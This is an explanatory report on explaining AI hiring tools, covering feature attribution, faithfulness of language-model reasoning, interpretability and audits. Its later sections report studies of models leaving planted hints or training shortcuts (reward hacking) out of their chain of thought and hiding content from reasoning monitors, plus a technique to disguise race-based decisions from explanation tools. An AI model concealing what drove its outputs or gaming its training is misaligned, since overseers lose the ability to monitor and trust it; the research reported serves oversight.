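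Experience is the main factor in one column and the test result is the main factor in the other, though the model and the applicant are the same. Both columns are correct. Most warehouse workers have about as much experience as this applicant, so experience does little to distinguish the applicant from them. Bordt and colleagues produced a more extreme case with an artificial dataset of two population groups. Changing the reference data from one group to the whole dataset moved almost all the credit from one feature to the other.

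If the cut-off is 70, both columns are also a poor basis for a rejection letter, because every contribution is positive even though the applicant failed. Comparing the applicant with people who narrowly passed would work better. Their average score would be above the applicant's 66, so the contributions would show where the applicant fell short.

Even on a scorecard, how much a factor contributes depends on the comparison group. At 3 points a year, ten years' experience contributes +18 points compared with a group that averages four years, and −6 compared with one that averages twelve. But the HR officer can ignore both figures and quote the 30 points on the card.

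### What a contribution does not show

Applicants want to know how a change in their details would affect the result, and they can't reliably infer this from a feature's contribution. Suppose the model adds points for each year of experience up to ten and deducts 2 points for each year after that. An applicant with twelve years may still score higher on experience than the group, which makes the contribution positive, even though one more year would lower the score.

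*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. The theorem covers methods whose contributions add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the average, and which treat features separately whenever the model does. These include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks. If the model is flexible enough, any contribution is compatible with any behaviour near the applicant, because the contribution also depends on how the model treats the distant reference group. Someone who knows only a feature's contribution can therefore do no better than guess whether raising that feature would raise the score.

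A theorem about all possible models might not matter for the ones people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's slope near the person's data, including LIME, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but not reliably. When a model is linear, all the methods give the right answer.

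The hiring vendor is more likely to use trees than neural networks. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) extends the negative results to trees, using a different test. Suppose the employer knows that the model is a decision tree and that it rejected applicant 4127. Many trees fit that description. An explanation is informative if it lets the employer rule out some of the ways the tree might treat other applicants. SHAP values rule out none for trees of unlimited depth, but they rule out some for trees of small depth. Counterfactuals are likewise uninformative for arbitrary smooth functions but informative for functions whose output cannot change too quickly.

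An individual explanation can still be true, but the employer cannot generalise from it without knowing something about the model's complexity. If a vendor limits the depth of its trees and states the limit in the manual, its explanations become more useful, even though they look the same.

#### Correlated features and conflicting methods

Rankings of feature importance can also be unstable when features carry largely the same information, such as income and the ratio of debt to income in a credit model. Retraining on the same data with a different random starting point can reverse which of them ranks as more important. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can at once reflect each trained model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in a definite place. In the paper's survey of 77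 public datasets, rankings were unstable in 68 per cent.

The proposed remedy is to train at least 25 versions of the model, average each feature's contribution across them, and report a tie where the difference between features is too small to be reliable. This works well for the part of the manual that explains which features generally matter. It is less suitable for a letter to applicant 4127, whose score came from one version. The vendor can still explain that version, but it should warn the employer that the stated reasons may change in January even if the applicant's data and score do not.

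Different methods also give conflicting explanations of the same model. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had often seen this. The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven features, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a simple additive model. The researchers also showed data scientists conflicting explanations. In 86 per cent of responses, the data scientists relied on an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or admitted they had no way to decide.

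Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the methods measure different things. In the twelve-item score, an extra year of experience adds 3 points for every applicant, while the Shapley contribution of experience is zero for an applicant with average experience. The disagreement causes problems for the employer if it uses one measure for some applicants and another for the rest, or if the vendor changes the method without telling anyone.

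### When the explainer has something to hide

This section has so far assumed that the vendor is trying to explain its model honestly. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer can deploy a model that decides purely by race while its LIME and SHAP explanations list only harmless features. An employer that treats such explanations as proof of fairness is therefore relying on the developer's honesty.

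Bordt and colleagues argue more broadly that, even without fraud, a bank and a customer contesting a loan refusal have opposing interests, and the bank supplies the explanation. The bank can choose the explanation method, the settings, the reference group and even the model, since several models may be equally accurate. In one of their tests, a linear regression and a random forest (an average of many decision trees) agreed on 94 per cent of predictions, yet their SHAP explanations differed for a person to whom both gave the same result. In another, the explanations of a classifier with 96 per cent accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of one trained on random labels. Because no single explanation is the correct one, the customer cannot show that the bank picked the wrong one.

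Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the explanations and test its decisions directly. This is convincing for suspected discrimination, and Caraker and colleagues reach a similar result for audits that use SHAP to look for features that stand in for sex or race. The case for ignoring explanations altogether is weaker between a vendor and an employer, because most of the time both want to find faulty scores. Bordt and colleagues treat the developer and the user of a system as a single party with shared interests, but the vendor's and employer's interests diverge when an applicant sues and each would prefer the other to be at fault. An employer can therefore use the vendor's explanations for daily work, but should not make them its only evidence in a dispute.

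### Matching methods to the AI Act

A vendor that needs post-hoc explanations has to choose a method. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rated ten methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as leaving out irrelevant features and giving similar people similar explanations. They also judged which properties each provision of the Act requires, and combined these judgements with the ratings into a score between 0 and 1.

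SHAP scored highest for every provision examined, with 0.84 for Articles 13 and 14 and 0.80 for the right to an explanation in Article 86. Anchors, which produces short if-then rules, came second for Article 86 with 0.68. The same formula gives 0.67 for DiCE, which generates counterfactuals, and 0.40 for LIME, which received the lowest possible ratings for stability and resistance to manipulation.

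The ranking is a reasonable first guide, but the numbers look more precise than they are. ChatGPT drafted the ratings and the researchers revised every one, but the ratings are still expert opinion. SHAP received full marks for including only features that matter and omitting none of them. That follows from SHAP's definition, but it does not help an applicant who wants to know what to change. SHAP's 4 out of 5 for resistance to manipulation is hard to reconcile with the attack by Slack and colleagues. The assessment also excludes models that people can read without a separate explanation method, so it cannot show whether the vendor needs any of these methods. Sovrano and colleagues say that a high score does not prove legal compliance.

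#### Explanation cards

The proposed explanation cards, which state what a reader can and cannot conclude, address some of the failures above. Günther and colleagues give a sample card for someone who was refused a loan for lack of savings. The bank suggests saving 100 German marks (the example uses old data). According to the card, this will work as long as the applicant's savings stay above that amount and the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might.

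Their card for SHAP addresses a mistake that even a doctor could easily make, which is to read the chart as a forecast of how the prediction would change if one feature changed. In a heart-disease model, the contribution of age can rise with age among similar patients even though the predicted risk for each of them would fall if only their age increased, because changing someone's age also changes the contributions of other features. To produce the card, software takes the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data, varies their ages, and draws a band around the resulting changes in the prediction. If the band is wide, the doctor should not read the chart as a forecast.

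A card for applicant 4127 could read: "With a forklift licence, you would have scored 70 and passed. More experience would not change this, but a lower test result could. We retrain the model every January." The vendor can work this out by hand for a scorecard, but for a complicated model it has to search for the range in which the advice holds, and that range is sometimes tiny. The sample loan card comes from a single decision tree, which makes the search easy. Günther and colleagues did not test whether the cards reduce misunderstandings, so the vendor should include them in its own test with recruiters.

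### Checks the employer can run

To test the model's explanations, the employer needs a test account in which staff can edit applications and have them scored and explained without affecting real applicants. It doesn't need to see inside the model. Fifty past applications that scored between 60 and 75 make a good sample, because a wrong reason is most likely to mislead someone in that range.

| Check | What to do | Warning sign |
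|---|---|---|
| Reference group | Ask the vendor to name the group and to repeat the calculation with another sensible one | The main factor changes, and the vendor cannot say why it chose the first group |
| Repetition | Request the explanation of the same application five times | The main factors differ |
| Small changes | Alter something trivial, such as one month of experience | The score hardly moves but the order of factors changes |
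| Deletion | Replace the main factor with typical values, then do the same with a factor listed as unimportant | The "unimportant" factor moves the score more |
| Counterfactual | Enter the suggested change, then go beyond it and vary other items | The application still fails, or passes only at one exact value |

If the vendor uses Shapley values, it is also worth checking that the contributions and the group's average add up to the score, as they must, apart from rounding and sampling error. This check catches software mistakes, but contributions that add up can still mislead.

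A deletion test will not reproduce the contributions exactly. In the two-feature example, replacing the applicant's experience with that of the other applicants lowers the score from 66 to 46 on average, a fall of 20 against a contribution of 15. Replacing the test result lowers it from 66 to 50, a fall of 16 against a contribution of 11. The falls add up to 36, more than the gap of 26, because the model adds extra points for having both. The employer should therefore check that the falls rank the factors in roughly the same order as the contributions do, and that large contributions go with large falls.

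Correlated features can make this test misleading. If the model uses both years of experience and number of previous jobs, deleting either one may change little because the other carries the same information, so the employer should also try deleting both together. Editing applications can also create impossible applicants, such as a 19-year-old with twenty years' experience, and the model's output for them is poor evidence of its output for real people.

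For a question about one feature, the employer can often query the model instead of relying on an explanation. Scoring an application with every whole number of years' experience from 0 to 40 takes 41 queries and shows where another year helps. Covering every combination of features takes far more. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would detect, with over 90 per cent reliability, whether a well-behaved model responds to small changes in any of ten features. A computer can run that many overnight, if the vendor doesn't charge for each one.

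## Explain the outputs of large language models

The vendor could replace its scoring model with a scorecard, but it has no equally readable substitute for the language model that writes the summaries. Suppose the summary of application 4127 reads: "Six years of warehouse work at two firms. No forklift licence. Short stays suggest limited commitment." The applicant objects to the last sentence, and the HR officer asks the vendor to explain it.

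When a language model writes a sentence about a job application, an HR officer may want to know whether the application supports it. Anyone can check that by reading the application, and the vendor can make the check quicker. The officer may instead want to know what produced the sentence inside the model, which nobody can fully explain. Much of what vendors offer as explanation helps people check a sentence, but customers easily mistake it for an account of how the model produced it.

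| What the vendor could hand over | What it shows | How well it reflects what produced the text | Can the employer get it today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source citations | The passage that should support each statement | Hardly at all, though it helps people check the statement | Yes, if the vendor builds them in |
| Token probabilities | How strongly the model favoured each word | Exactly, but only for the choice of words | With some models |
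| The model's explanation afterwards | An argument for the text | Poorly | Yes, with almost any model |
| Chain of thought, or a summary of it | Text the model wrote before its answer | Partly, depending on the model and the task | In full from some developers, in summary from others |
| Analysis of internal activity | Some of the concepts and steps in the computation | Well where experiments confirm it, but with large gaps | Not with a closed model |

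### Link each statement to the application

Citations are easy to add and are probably the most useful item in the table. The vendor's software numbers the lines of the application, instructs the model to cite line numbers for every statement, and displays those lines when the recruiter clicks. A recruiter who checked the lines cited for "limited commitment" would find two jobs of three years each. Those are not short stays, so the recruiter could strike out the sentence without knowing anything about the model.

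The model generates the line numbers the same way as the rest of the text, so they can be wrong too. Ordinary software can confirm that line 14 exists and contains any words the summary quotes from it. Deciding whether line 14 supports the statement takes judgement, so the vendor has to check a sample. If two people examine 200 statements and find that the cited lines support 188 of them, the manual can report that count. The true rate is probably between 90 and 97 per cent.

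The recruiter has to search the whole application to verify "No forklift licence", because no single line can show that something is missing. Omissions are harder still to notice. If the summary leaves out a degree, it contains no statement about the degree that could carry a citation. The vendor should therefore also have software list every licence, degree and job in the application and flag those that the summary doesn't mention.

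Even a correct citation doesn't show why the model wrote the sentence. If the file also contains a manager's note calling the applicant unreliable, that note may have caused the remark about commitment, even though the citation points to the job dates.

### Token probabilities measure the wording

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every token it could write next, and the software picks one. Only some developers return these probabilities to their customers, but a vendor that runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) can always record them.

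Because the probabilities come straight from the computation, it is tempting to show them to recruiters as a confidence score. But a model may give "licence" 50 per cent and "certificate" 45 per cent simply because both words suit the same document. The probability of a whole sentence also falls as the sentence gets longer:

*P(sentence) = P(token 1) × P(token 2, given token 1) × P(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …*

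A true sentence of twenty tokens, each with a probability of 95 per cent, has an overall probability of 36 per cent. Conversely, if the scanning software misread "forklift licence" as "fork lift service", the model may assign a probability near 100 per cent to the false statement that there is no licence.

Generating the summary ten times and comparing what the versions claim is more informative. If "limited commitment" appears in only three of them, the recruiter has a reason to doubt it. This costs about ten times as much and cannot catch an error that all ten versions share, such as the misread licence.

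### Asking the model why

The HR officer could ask the model why it wrote the sentence, but the reply, however fluent, may not accurately describe the computation that produced the summary. The model generates the reply as a new output, based on the conversation so far.

Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, measured how often models' explanations of their outputs name a cause that the researchers had planted. They asked three open-weight models for lists in which one item almost always appeared, such as Einstein among the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that told it to leave that item out. For Einstein, the sentence gave either an absurd reason (hatred of humans) or a plausible one (propagandists had misused his name). Across 50 such requests, the share of lists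 containing the expected item fell from over 99 per cent to between 7 and 44 per cent, depending on the model and the reason.

The researchers then asked why the item was missing. When the planted reason was absurd, the models named it in 1 to 18 per cent of cases. When it was plausible, the smallest model named it in 14 per cent of cases, DeepSeek-R1 in 35 per cent and the largest Qwen model in 71 per cent. Most of the other replies gave a respectable reason, such as a wish for variety among scientific fields.

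The rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low, because the researchers seem to have asked the question even when the item had stayed on the list, which happened most often with that model. A planted sentence is also an unusual kind of cause. But explanations that so often leave out a known cause are poor evidence about unknown causes. If the vendor offers them at all, recruiters should treat them as arguments to check against the application, and the screen should not label them "Why the system wrote this".

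### What a chain of thought reveals

Many current models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before the answer. This text is a better candidate for an explanation because the model uses it to compute the answer. The experiment by Hao and colleagues confirms this, since changing the reasoning changed the lists. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) defines a chain of thought as faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on. A faithful chain can still contain bad reasoning. For example, if a model treats any gap in a CV as a sign of laziness and its chain of thought includes that step, the chain is faithful and the employer can see the fault in the model's reasoning.

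#### Tests with planted hints

To test faithfulness, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours answer B. If the answer changes to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. *CRoS* (2026) counts only cases in which the hint turned a correct answer into the wrong answer it suggested. The score is the share of those cases in which the reasoning also acknowledges the hint's influence. If the hint changes 80 of 200 answers in this way and the reasoning acknowledges it in 20 of those 80, the score is 25 per cent.

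Anthropic's researchers ran a test of this kind in 2025, using six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in that test Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of the cases where it had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

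Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which the models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in these cases ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. For hints that played on a model's tendency to agree with the user, the average rate was 53.9 per cent. A recruiter's opinion in the applicant's file would probably have a similar effect.

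The scores also depend on the marking method. Young reports that three methods of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A developer that advertises "80 per cent faithful reasoning" should therefore disclose the hints, questions and marking method it used.

A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young interprets this as systematic suppression, which seems too strong, because answers don't normally list everything that influenced them. But an employer who sees only the finished summary will miss most of these acknowledgements.

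#### Why summaries are a hard case

A model tends to write out its reasoning when it needs the text to reach the answer. Dhoot reports this pattern in eleven models in *Where does hint following and concealment arise*. The models readily followed simple hints, but when using a hint required real computation, they had to write that computation down.

Summarising a two-page CV takes little written reasoning. The model can produce "Short stays suggest limited commitment" without any written calculation, so the vendor should expect a less complete chain of thought than for a difficult tax question. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines summaries that depart from their source text, using 940 cases and three models. One of its categories of reasoning covers chains of thought that plan a faithful summary but precede an unfaithful one. It also warns that two models can produce identical unfaithful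 summaries after entirely different reasoning.

Making the model reason at length won't necessarily improve the summary. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (2025), GPT-5, which reasons internally, produced the summaries most faithful to their sources. But among the methods compared, those whose summaries most resembled the reference summaries tended to be less faithful to the source. The vendor should compare its own summaries with and without reasoning before paying for the extra text.

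#### Readable steps can mislead

A reader also has to work out which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this on mathematics problems with small Qwen models. They cut the reasoning after each step and had the model finish it 50 times from that point:

*importance of a step = share of runs that reach the original answer after the step − share that reach it before the step*

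In one chain of thought, two steps introduced a re-check in nearly the same words, but only one had any effect: it uncovered a sign error and raised the share from about 52 to 94 per cent. When the researchers asked other language models to pick out the important steps from the text alone, the more capable ones did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score.

The reasoning steps often had little effect on the answer. With its reasoning mode on, the smallest Qwen model was already likely to reach the correct answer from the first step in 61 per cent of responses. A recruiter who reads the reasoning behind a summary may likewise focus on a remark, such as one about a gap in employment, that had no effect on the result. The vendor could measure a remark's effect for an open-weight model, but it would have to generate thousands of continuations for each long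 chain of thought.

#### Training can make reasoning more or less faithful

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A shortcut here is a way of scoring well in training without doing the task properly. According to the model's safety card, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms connected with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning during the run, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning grew from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

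In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop. The affected run was small and produced no model that Google sells. But a vendor could easily make the same mistake. If it fine-tunes an open-weight model and rewards reasoning that looks fair and professional, the model may learn to leave out the unfair parts of its reasoning while still acting on them.

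Training can also help. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026), models learned arithmetic from problems that came with hints. Three-quarters of the hints were correct, so a model could get about 75 per cent of the answers right by copying them. Each of four changes to the training made the models mention the hints much more often in their written reasoning. The paper's measurements suggest that the answers also came to depend more on that reasoning. However, arithmetic is far simpler than judging a job application, and the vendor can't apply such changes to a closed model.

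#### The newest models write less of their reasoning down

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people oversee these systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

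How much a model can work out without writing it down bears directly on explanations of its outputs. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes a study that gave models mathematics problems and allowed no written working. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed problems that would take about six. Recent models were also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. That test used explicit instructions, so it doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

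OpenAI's researchers expect the trend to continue, with models becoming harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more capable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) studied how well models solve problems without written reasoning and how well they can control what their written reasoning contains. Models that predict text better also reason better without writing, and some changes in model design improve this ability too. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect.

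The same upgrade may therefore give the vendor better summaries but less complete reasoning. The vendor should still keep whatever reasoning it can get, especially for an agent. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that, in practical settings, monitors given the reasoning did better than those given only the actions, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor.

#### What developers let customers see

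A vendor can store only the reasoning that the model's developer returns. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the main developers' documentation in May 2026, and *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) made a similar survey in March.

| Developer | What customers could get in spring 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Full text, a summary written by a model, or nothing, depending on the model and the setting; the default for the Fable and Mythos models was nothing |
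| OpenAI | A summary and a count of the reasoning tokens, but not the reasoning itself |
| Google | Reasoning displayed beside the response in its Agent Studio console |
| DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral | Raw reasoning |

These settings change often, so the vendor should check the current documentation for the model version it licenses. It should also tell the employer which kind of text it stores. A chain of thought may leave out something that influenced the output, and a summary of it may leave out more. If the vendor labels the summary "model reasoning" in the log, the compliance officer will give it too much weight.

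The vendor could also ask the developer for measurements. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes an indicator for each of five conditions that must hold for monitoring to work, so that customers could see where monitoring first fails. These measurements would describe the model in general, so the vendor would still need to test the reasoning behind CV summaries.

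### Look inside the model

Since the written reasoning is incomplete, some researchers study the computation directly. This field, mechanistic interpretability, looks for meaningful parts inside a trained network and for the connections between them. A common method works roughly as follows:

1. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model and record its internal activity. At each layer and each token, this is a list of thousands of numbers.
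2. They train a second network to rewrite each list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary. The patterns are called features.
3. They read the passages in which a feature is most active and give it a label, such as "job ended early".
4. They calculate which features strengthen or weaken others in later layers. A group of connected features that produces some behaviour is a circuit.
5. They switch a feature off, or turn it up, and run the model again. If the output changes as the circuit predicts, they have evidence that the label and the connections are right.

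As a formula, the second step is:

*internal activity ≈ strength₁ × feature₁ + strength₂ × feature₂ + … + remainder*

The resulting account is incomplete, partly because the dictionary fails to capture the remainder. The labels also make it incomplete, since a feature may respond to texts that nobody examined.

Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, used the method to explain a drop in Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy. The model answered all 129 questions correctly when choosing between two possible answers, but its accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent when they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm. They traced the fall to harm-detection features that interacted with a refusal feature and drew the model's attention away from the correct answer. Suppressing the refusal feature alone raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

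That is a causal explanation, confirmed by an experiment. But it took specialists with full access to the model, and it covers one narrow behaviour that they chose because it was simple to trigger and measure. By contrast, a sentence about an applicant's commitment depends on the whole CV, the instructions and every word that precedes it in the summary.

Anthropic's researchers reported in 2025 that their circuit-tracing method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for prompts of a few dozen words, they needed hours to make sense of the result. Tools have improved since, but explaining one sentence from each of 5,000 applications a year, at three hours per sentence, would take 15,000 hours, or about nine full-time specialists, and most of the explanations might still be unsatisfactory.

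#### Two leading laboratories have changed their aims

Anthropic's interpretability team used to work mainly towards a full understanding of how models compute their answers. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that over the past year it has moved to research that should help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring a model's internal activity and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team made this change partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar, earlier move by Google DeepMind's team from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it can measure its progress.

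Both teams still study the inner workings of models, and Lindsey considers this work more urgent than before. But a vendor that promises to fully explain its language model's computation is promising something that two of the best-equipped teams no longer treat as their main goal.

Their newer methods are meant to give quicker, partial readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved "lens" that lists the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. In their tests, it was more reliable than two earlier versions at finding the intermediate results used in the model's reasoning. Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text. Such a translation is easier to use than a diagram of features, but a model produces it, so someone has to test whether it is right.

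#### Why the vendor cannot do this through an API

The vendor's software uses the licensed model through an API, an interface that accepts text and returns text. All the methods above require access to the numbers inside the model, and most also require the ability to change them. With a closed model, the vendor has neither, and the developer has commercial and security reasons for withholding both.

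An open-weight model removes that obstacle. Ayonrinde and Lindsey have released their code and a demonstration on a Qwen model, so an engineer at the vendor could look for the concept "unreliable" while the model summarises application 4127. Finding it would suggest an explanation, but the engineer would still need to show that the concept affected the sentence, and few software vendors employ anyone trained to do that.

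Researchers have also tried to build language models that are easier to interpret from the start. One approach sends the computation through a layer of units that stand for named concepts. Another sets most of a model's connections to zero during training, so that its circuits are small enough to trace. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers used this second approach to find compact circuits for simple tasks, but their models were far smaller and less capable than commercial ones. An interpretable model that writes poor summaries would leave recruiters with more errors to catch, even if engineers could explain each one.

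### Test suspected causes from outside

Despite these limits, the vendor can investigate what causes an output, because it controls the model's input. Punzi and colleagues list ablation tests among the evidence that a vendor can collect even with a closed model. In an ablation test, as in the deletion test for scores, the vendor removes an item from the CV and checks whether the summary changes.

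Suppose the HR officer suspects that the manager's note caused the remark about application 4127. The wording varies between runs, so the vendor uses the logged input to generate the summary 20 times with the note and 20 times without it, then counts how often a remark about commitment appears in each set. If the counts are 14 and 1, the note clearly makes the remark more likely. If they are 14 and 13, something else probably caused it, and the vendor can test the job dates next.

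The same method can reveal patterns across applicants. The vendor could take 200 applications, copy each one, changing only the applicant's age, and compare the summaries. If "may be overqualified" appears in 30 summaries of the older applicants and 12 of the younger ones, age is influencing the text. The vendor can establish this without finding an "age" feature inside the model or asking the model whether age mattered.

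These tests cover only the causes that someone thinks of trying. The vendor may also have to remove two items together to see an effect, as with correlated features in a scoring model. The vendor must run the tests on the model version that produced the output, before the developer retires it.

### What the vendor can promise about a summary

| Subject | What the vendor can truthfully promise | What it cannot promise |
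|---|---|---|
| Sources | Each positive statement links to lines in the application. In our test, the lines supported 188 of 200 statements | The model wrote the statement because of those lines |
| Errors | In our test, 12 of 300 summaries left out a licence or degree | This particular summary is complete |
| Record | We keep the application, our instructions, the model version, the settings and the summary | Running the model again will produce the same words |
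| Reasoning | We keep the reasoning text, or the summary of it, that the developer returns | The text mentions everything that influenced the summary |
| Causes | We will test whether a named item, such as a note or a date of birth, changes the summary | We can identify the true cause of each sentence |

The HR officer can use the promises in the middle column to answer the applicant. The officer can say that the summary wrongly described two three-year jobs as short stays, and that a recruiter has now assessed the application without the summary. If the error influenced the rejection, the applicant needs a new decision more than a theory of how the model produced it.

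The vendor can also prevent such sentences by using the language model only to extract facts, each with its line number, and having ordinary software insert them into fixed templates: "Warehouse work: 6 years, 2 employers. Licences: none found." Young describes a related method in which a model translates a question into program code that computes the answer. This makes the last step explainable by design, but the method doesn't work for open-ended reasoning that nobody can express as code. A CV summary produced from templates would be somewhat less fluent and would lack any useful inferences the model might have drawn. It could no longer include remarks about a candidate's commitment, and although the model could still make extraction errors, a recruiter could check for them against the cited lines.

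## Give auditors the access that deployers do not get

The vendor can tell the employer that it keeps every summary and that 12 of the 300 summaries in its test left out a licence or degree, but the employer usually cannot check either claim. An auditor with enough access could check the first by comparing the log with the stored applications, and the second by rerunning the test on new applications and counting the omissions.

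An audit can establish that the vendor built the system as described, and that the system stays within stated limits on the cases the auditor tried, without anyone knowing how the language model computes a summary. Interpretability would add grounds for predicting what the system does in other cases. An auditor who reads the twelve-item scorecard and finds no item for gaps in employment knows that no future applicant will lose points for the gap itself. To check the language model for the same problem, the auditor has to feed it CVs with gaps and read the summaries, and the next CV might still produce an unexpected summary.

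*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) explains how reading a program's code and testing it work together. If an analyst can show from the code that the program treats a whole class of inputs identically, testing one input from that class is enough. Without that knowledge, the analyst can infer little from a test about other inputs, even ones that differ only slightly.

Much of an audit may involve no testing. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* divides its checks into controls, which concern documents, procedures and safeguards, and tests of how the system behaves. All seven of its checks on human oversight are controls, such as confirming that a person can override the system. The hiring software could pass all seven even if recruiters caught only 12 of 40 wrong outputs, as the reviewers did in the hypothetical acceptance test.

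### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose an auditor runs 300 applications through the software and every summary mentions every licence. The failure rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The auditor looks for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3 ÷ n*

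| Tests, all passed | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Failures this still allows in 5,000 applications |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 475 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 50 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5 |

If the true failure rate were 1 per cent, 300 tests would all pass only about one time in twenty. One failure among the 300 would raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 1.0 to about 1.6 per cent.

The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and that future applications resemble the tested ones. Three hundred CVs written with the same template are closer to one test than to 300. If only 30 of the applications were scans, the first row of the table applies to scans, and up to 9.5 per cent of them could fail. If the sample contained no Polish certificates, the result gives no information about them. It also does not cover applicants who hide text in a CV to manipulate the summary, because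 they are looking for the rare input that fails.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) state in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box without further assumptions. They add that a developer who knows the test cases can correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor should therefore draw fresh applications and not show them to the vendor beforehand.

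### Levels of access

Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access. The table applies them to the hiring product.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can submit applications and read scores and summaries | Error rates; whether changing only the age changes the result | Failures nobody thought to try; most causes |
| Grey-box (partial) | Also some internal figures, such as token probabilities | How close the model came to writing something else | Most of the computation |
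| White-box | Parameters and internal activity, and the ability to train the model further | Inputs built to cause failure; some of the concepts the model represents; abilities that training has only suppressed | The developer's reasons, data and earlier test results |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, internal test results, help from staff | Whether the vendor followed its own procedure; where a fault came from | Whether the finished product behaves as the documents describe |

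White-box access lets auditors search for failures much more efficiently. An auditor with the model's parameters can calculate which changes to a CV would push the output towards a chosen error and try those first, rather than guessing, as an auditor limited to queries must.

White-box access can also provide evidence that a failure is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might tell users what they want to hear based on their politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations in which this didn't happen. With white-box access, the auditor can train a separate program to read the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If the program fails, the model is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. But the program may also fail because it is too weak, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

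The vendor's documents and staff help the auditor decide what to test. If the training records show that the vendor trained its scoring system on decisions by one company's recruiters, the auditor can test for those recruiters' likely prejudices. If the vendor has already tested the system thoroughly on German CVs, the auditor can spend the time on English ones.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on black-box access and calls it the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box results accurately reflect how the system would behave in practice, the same test works on any kind of model, and this access carries fewer risks than stronger forms. This is compatible with the argument of Casper and colleagues, who also want black-box tests. An auditor can use queries to find out whether older applicants get lower scores, but probably not to find a rare trigger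 that somebody planted in the model.

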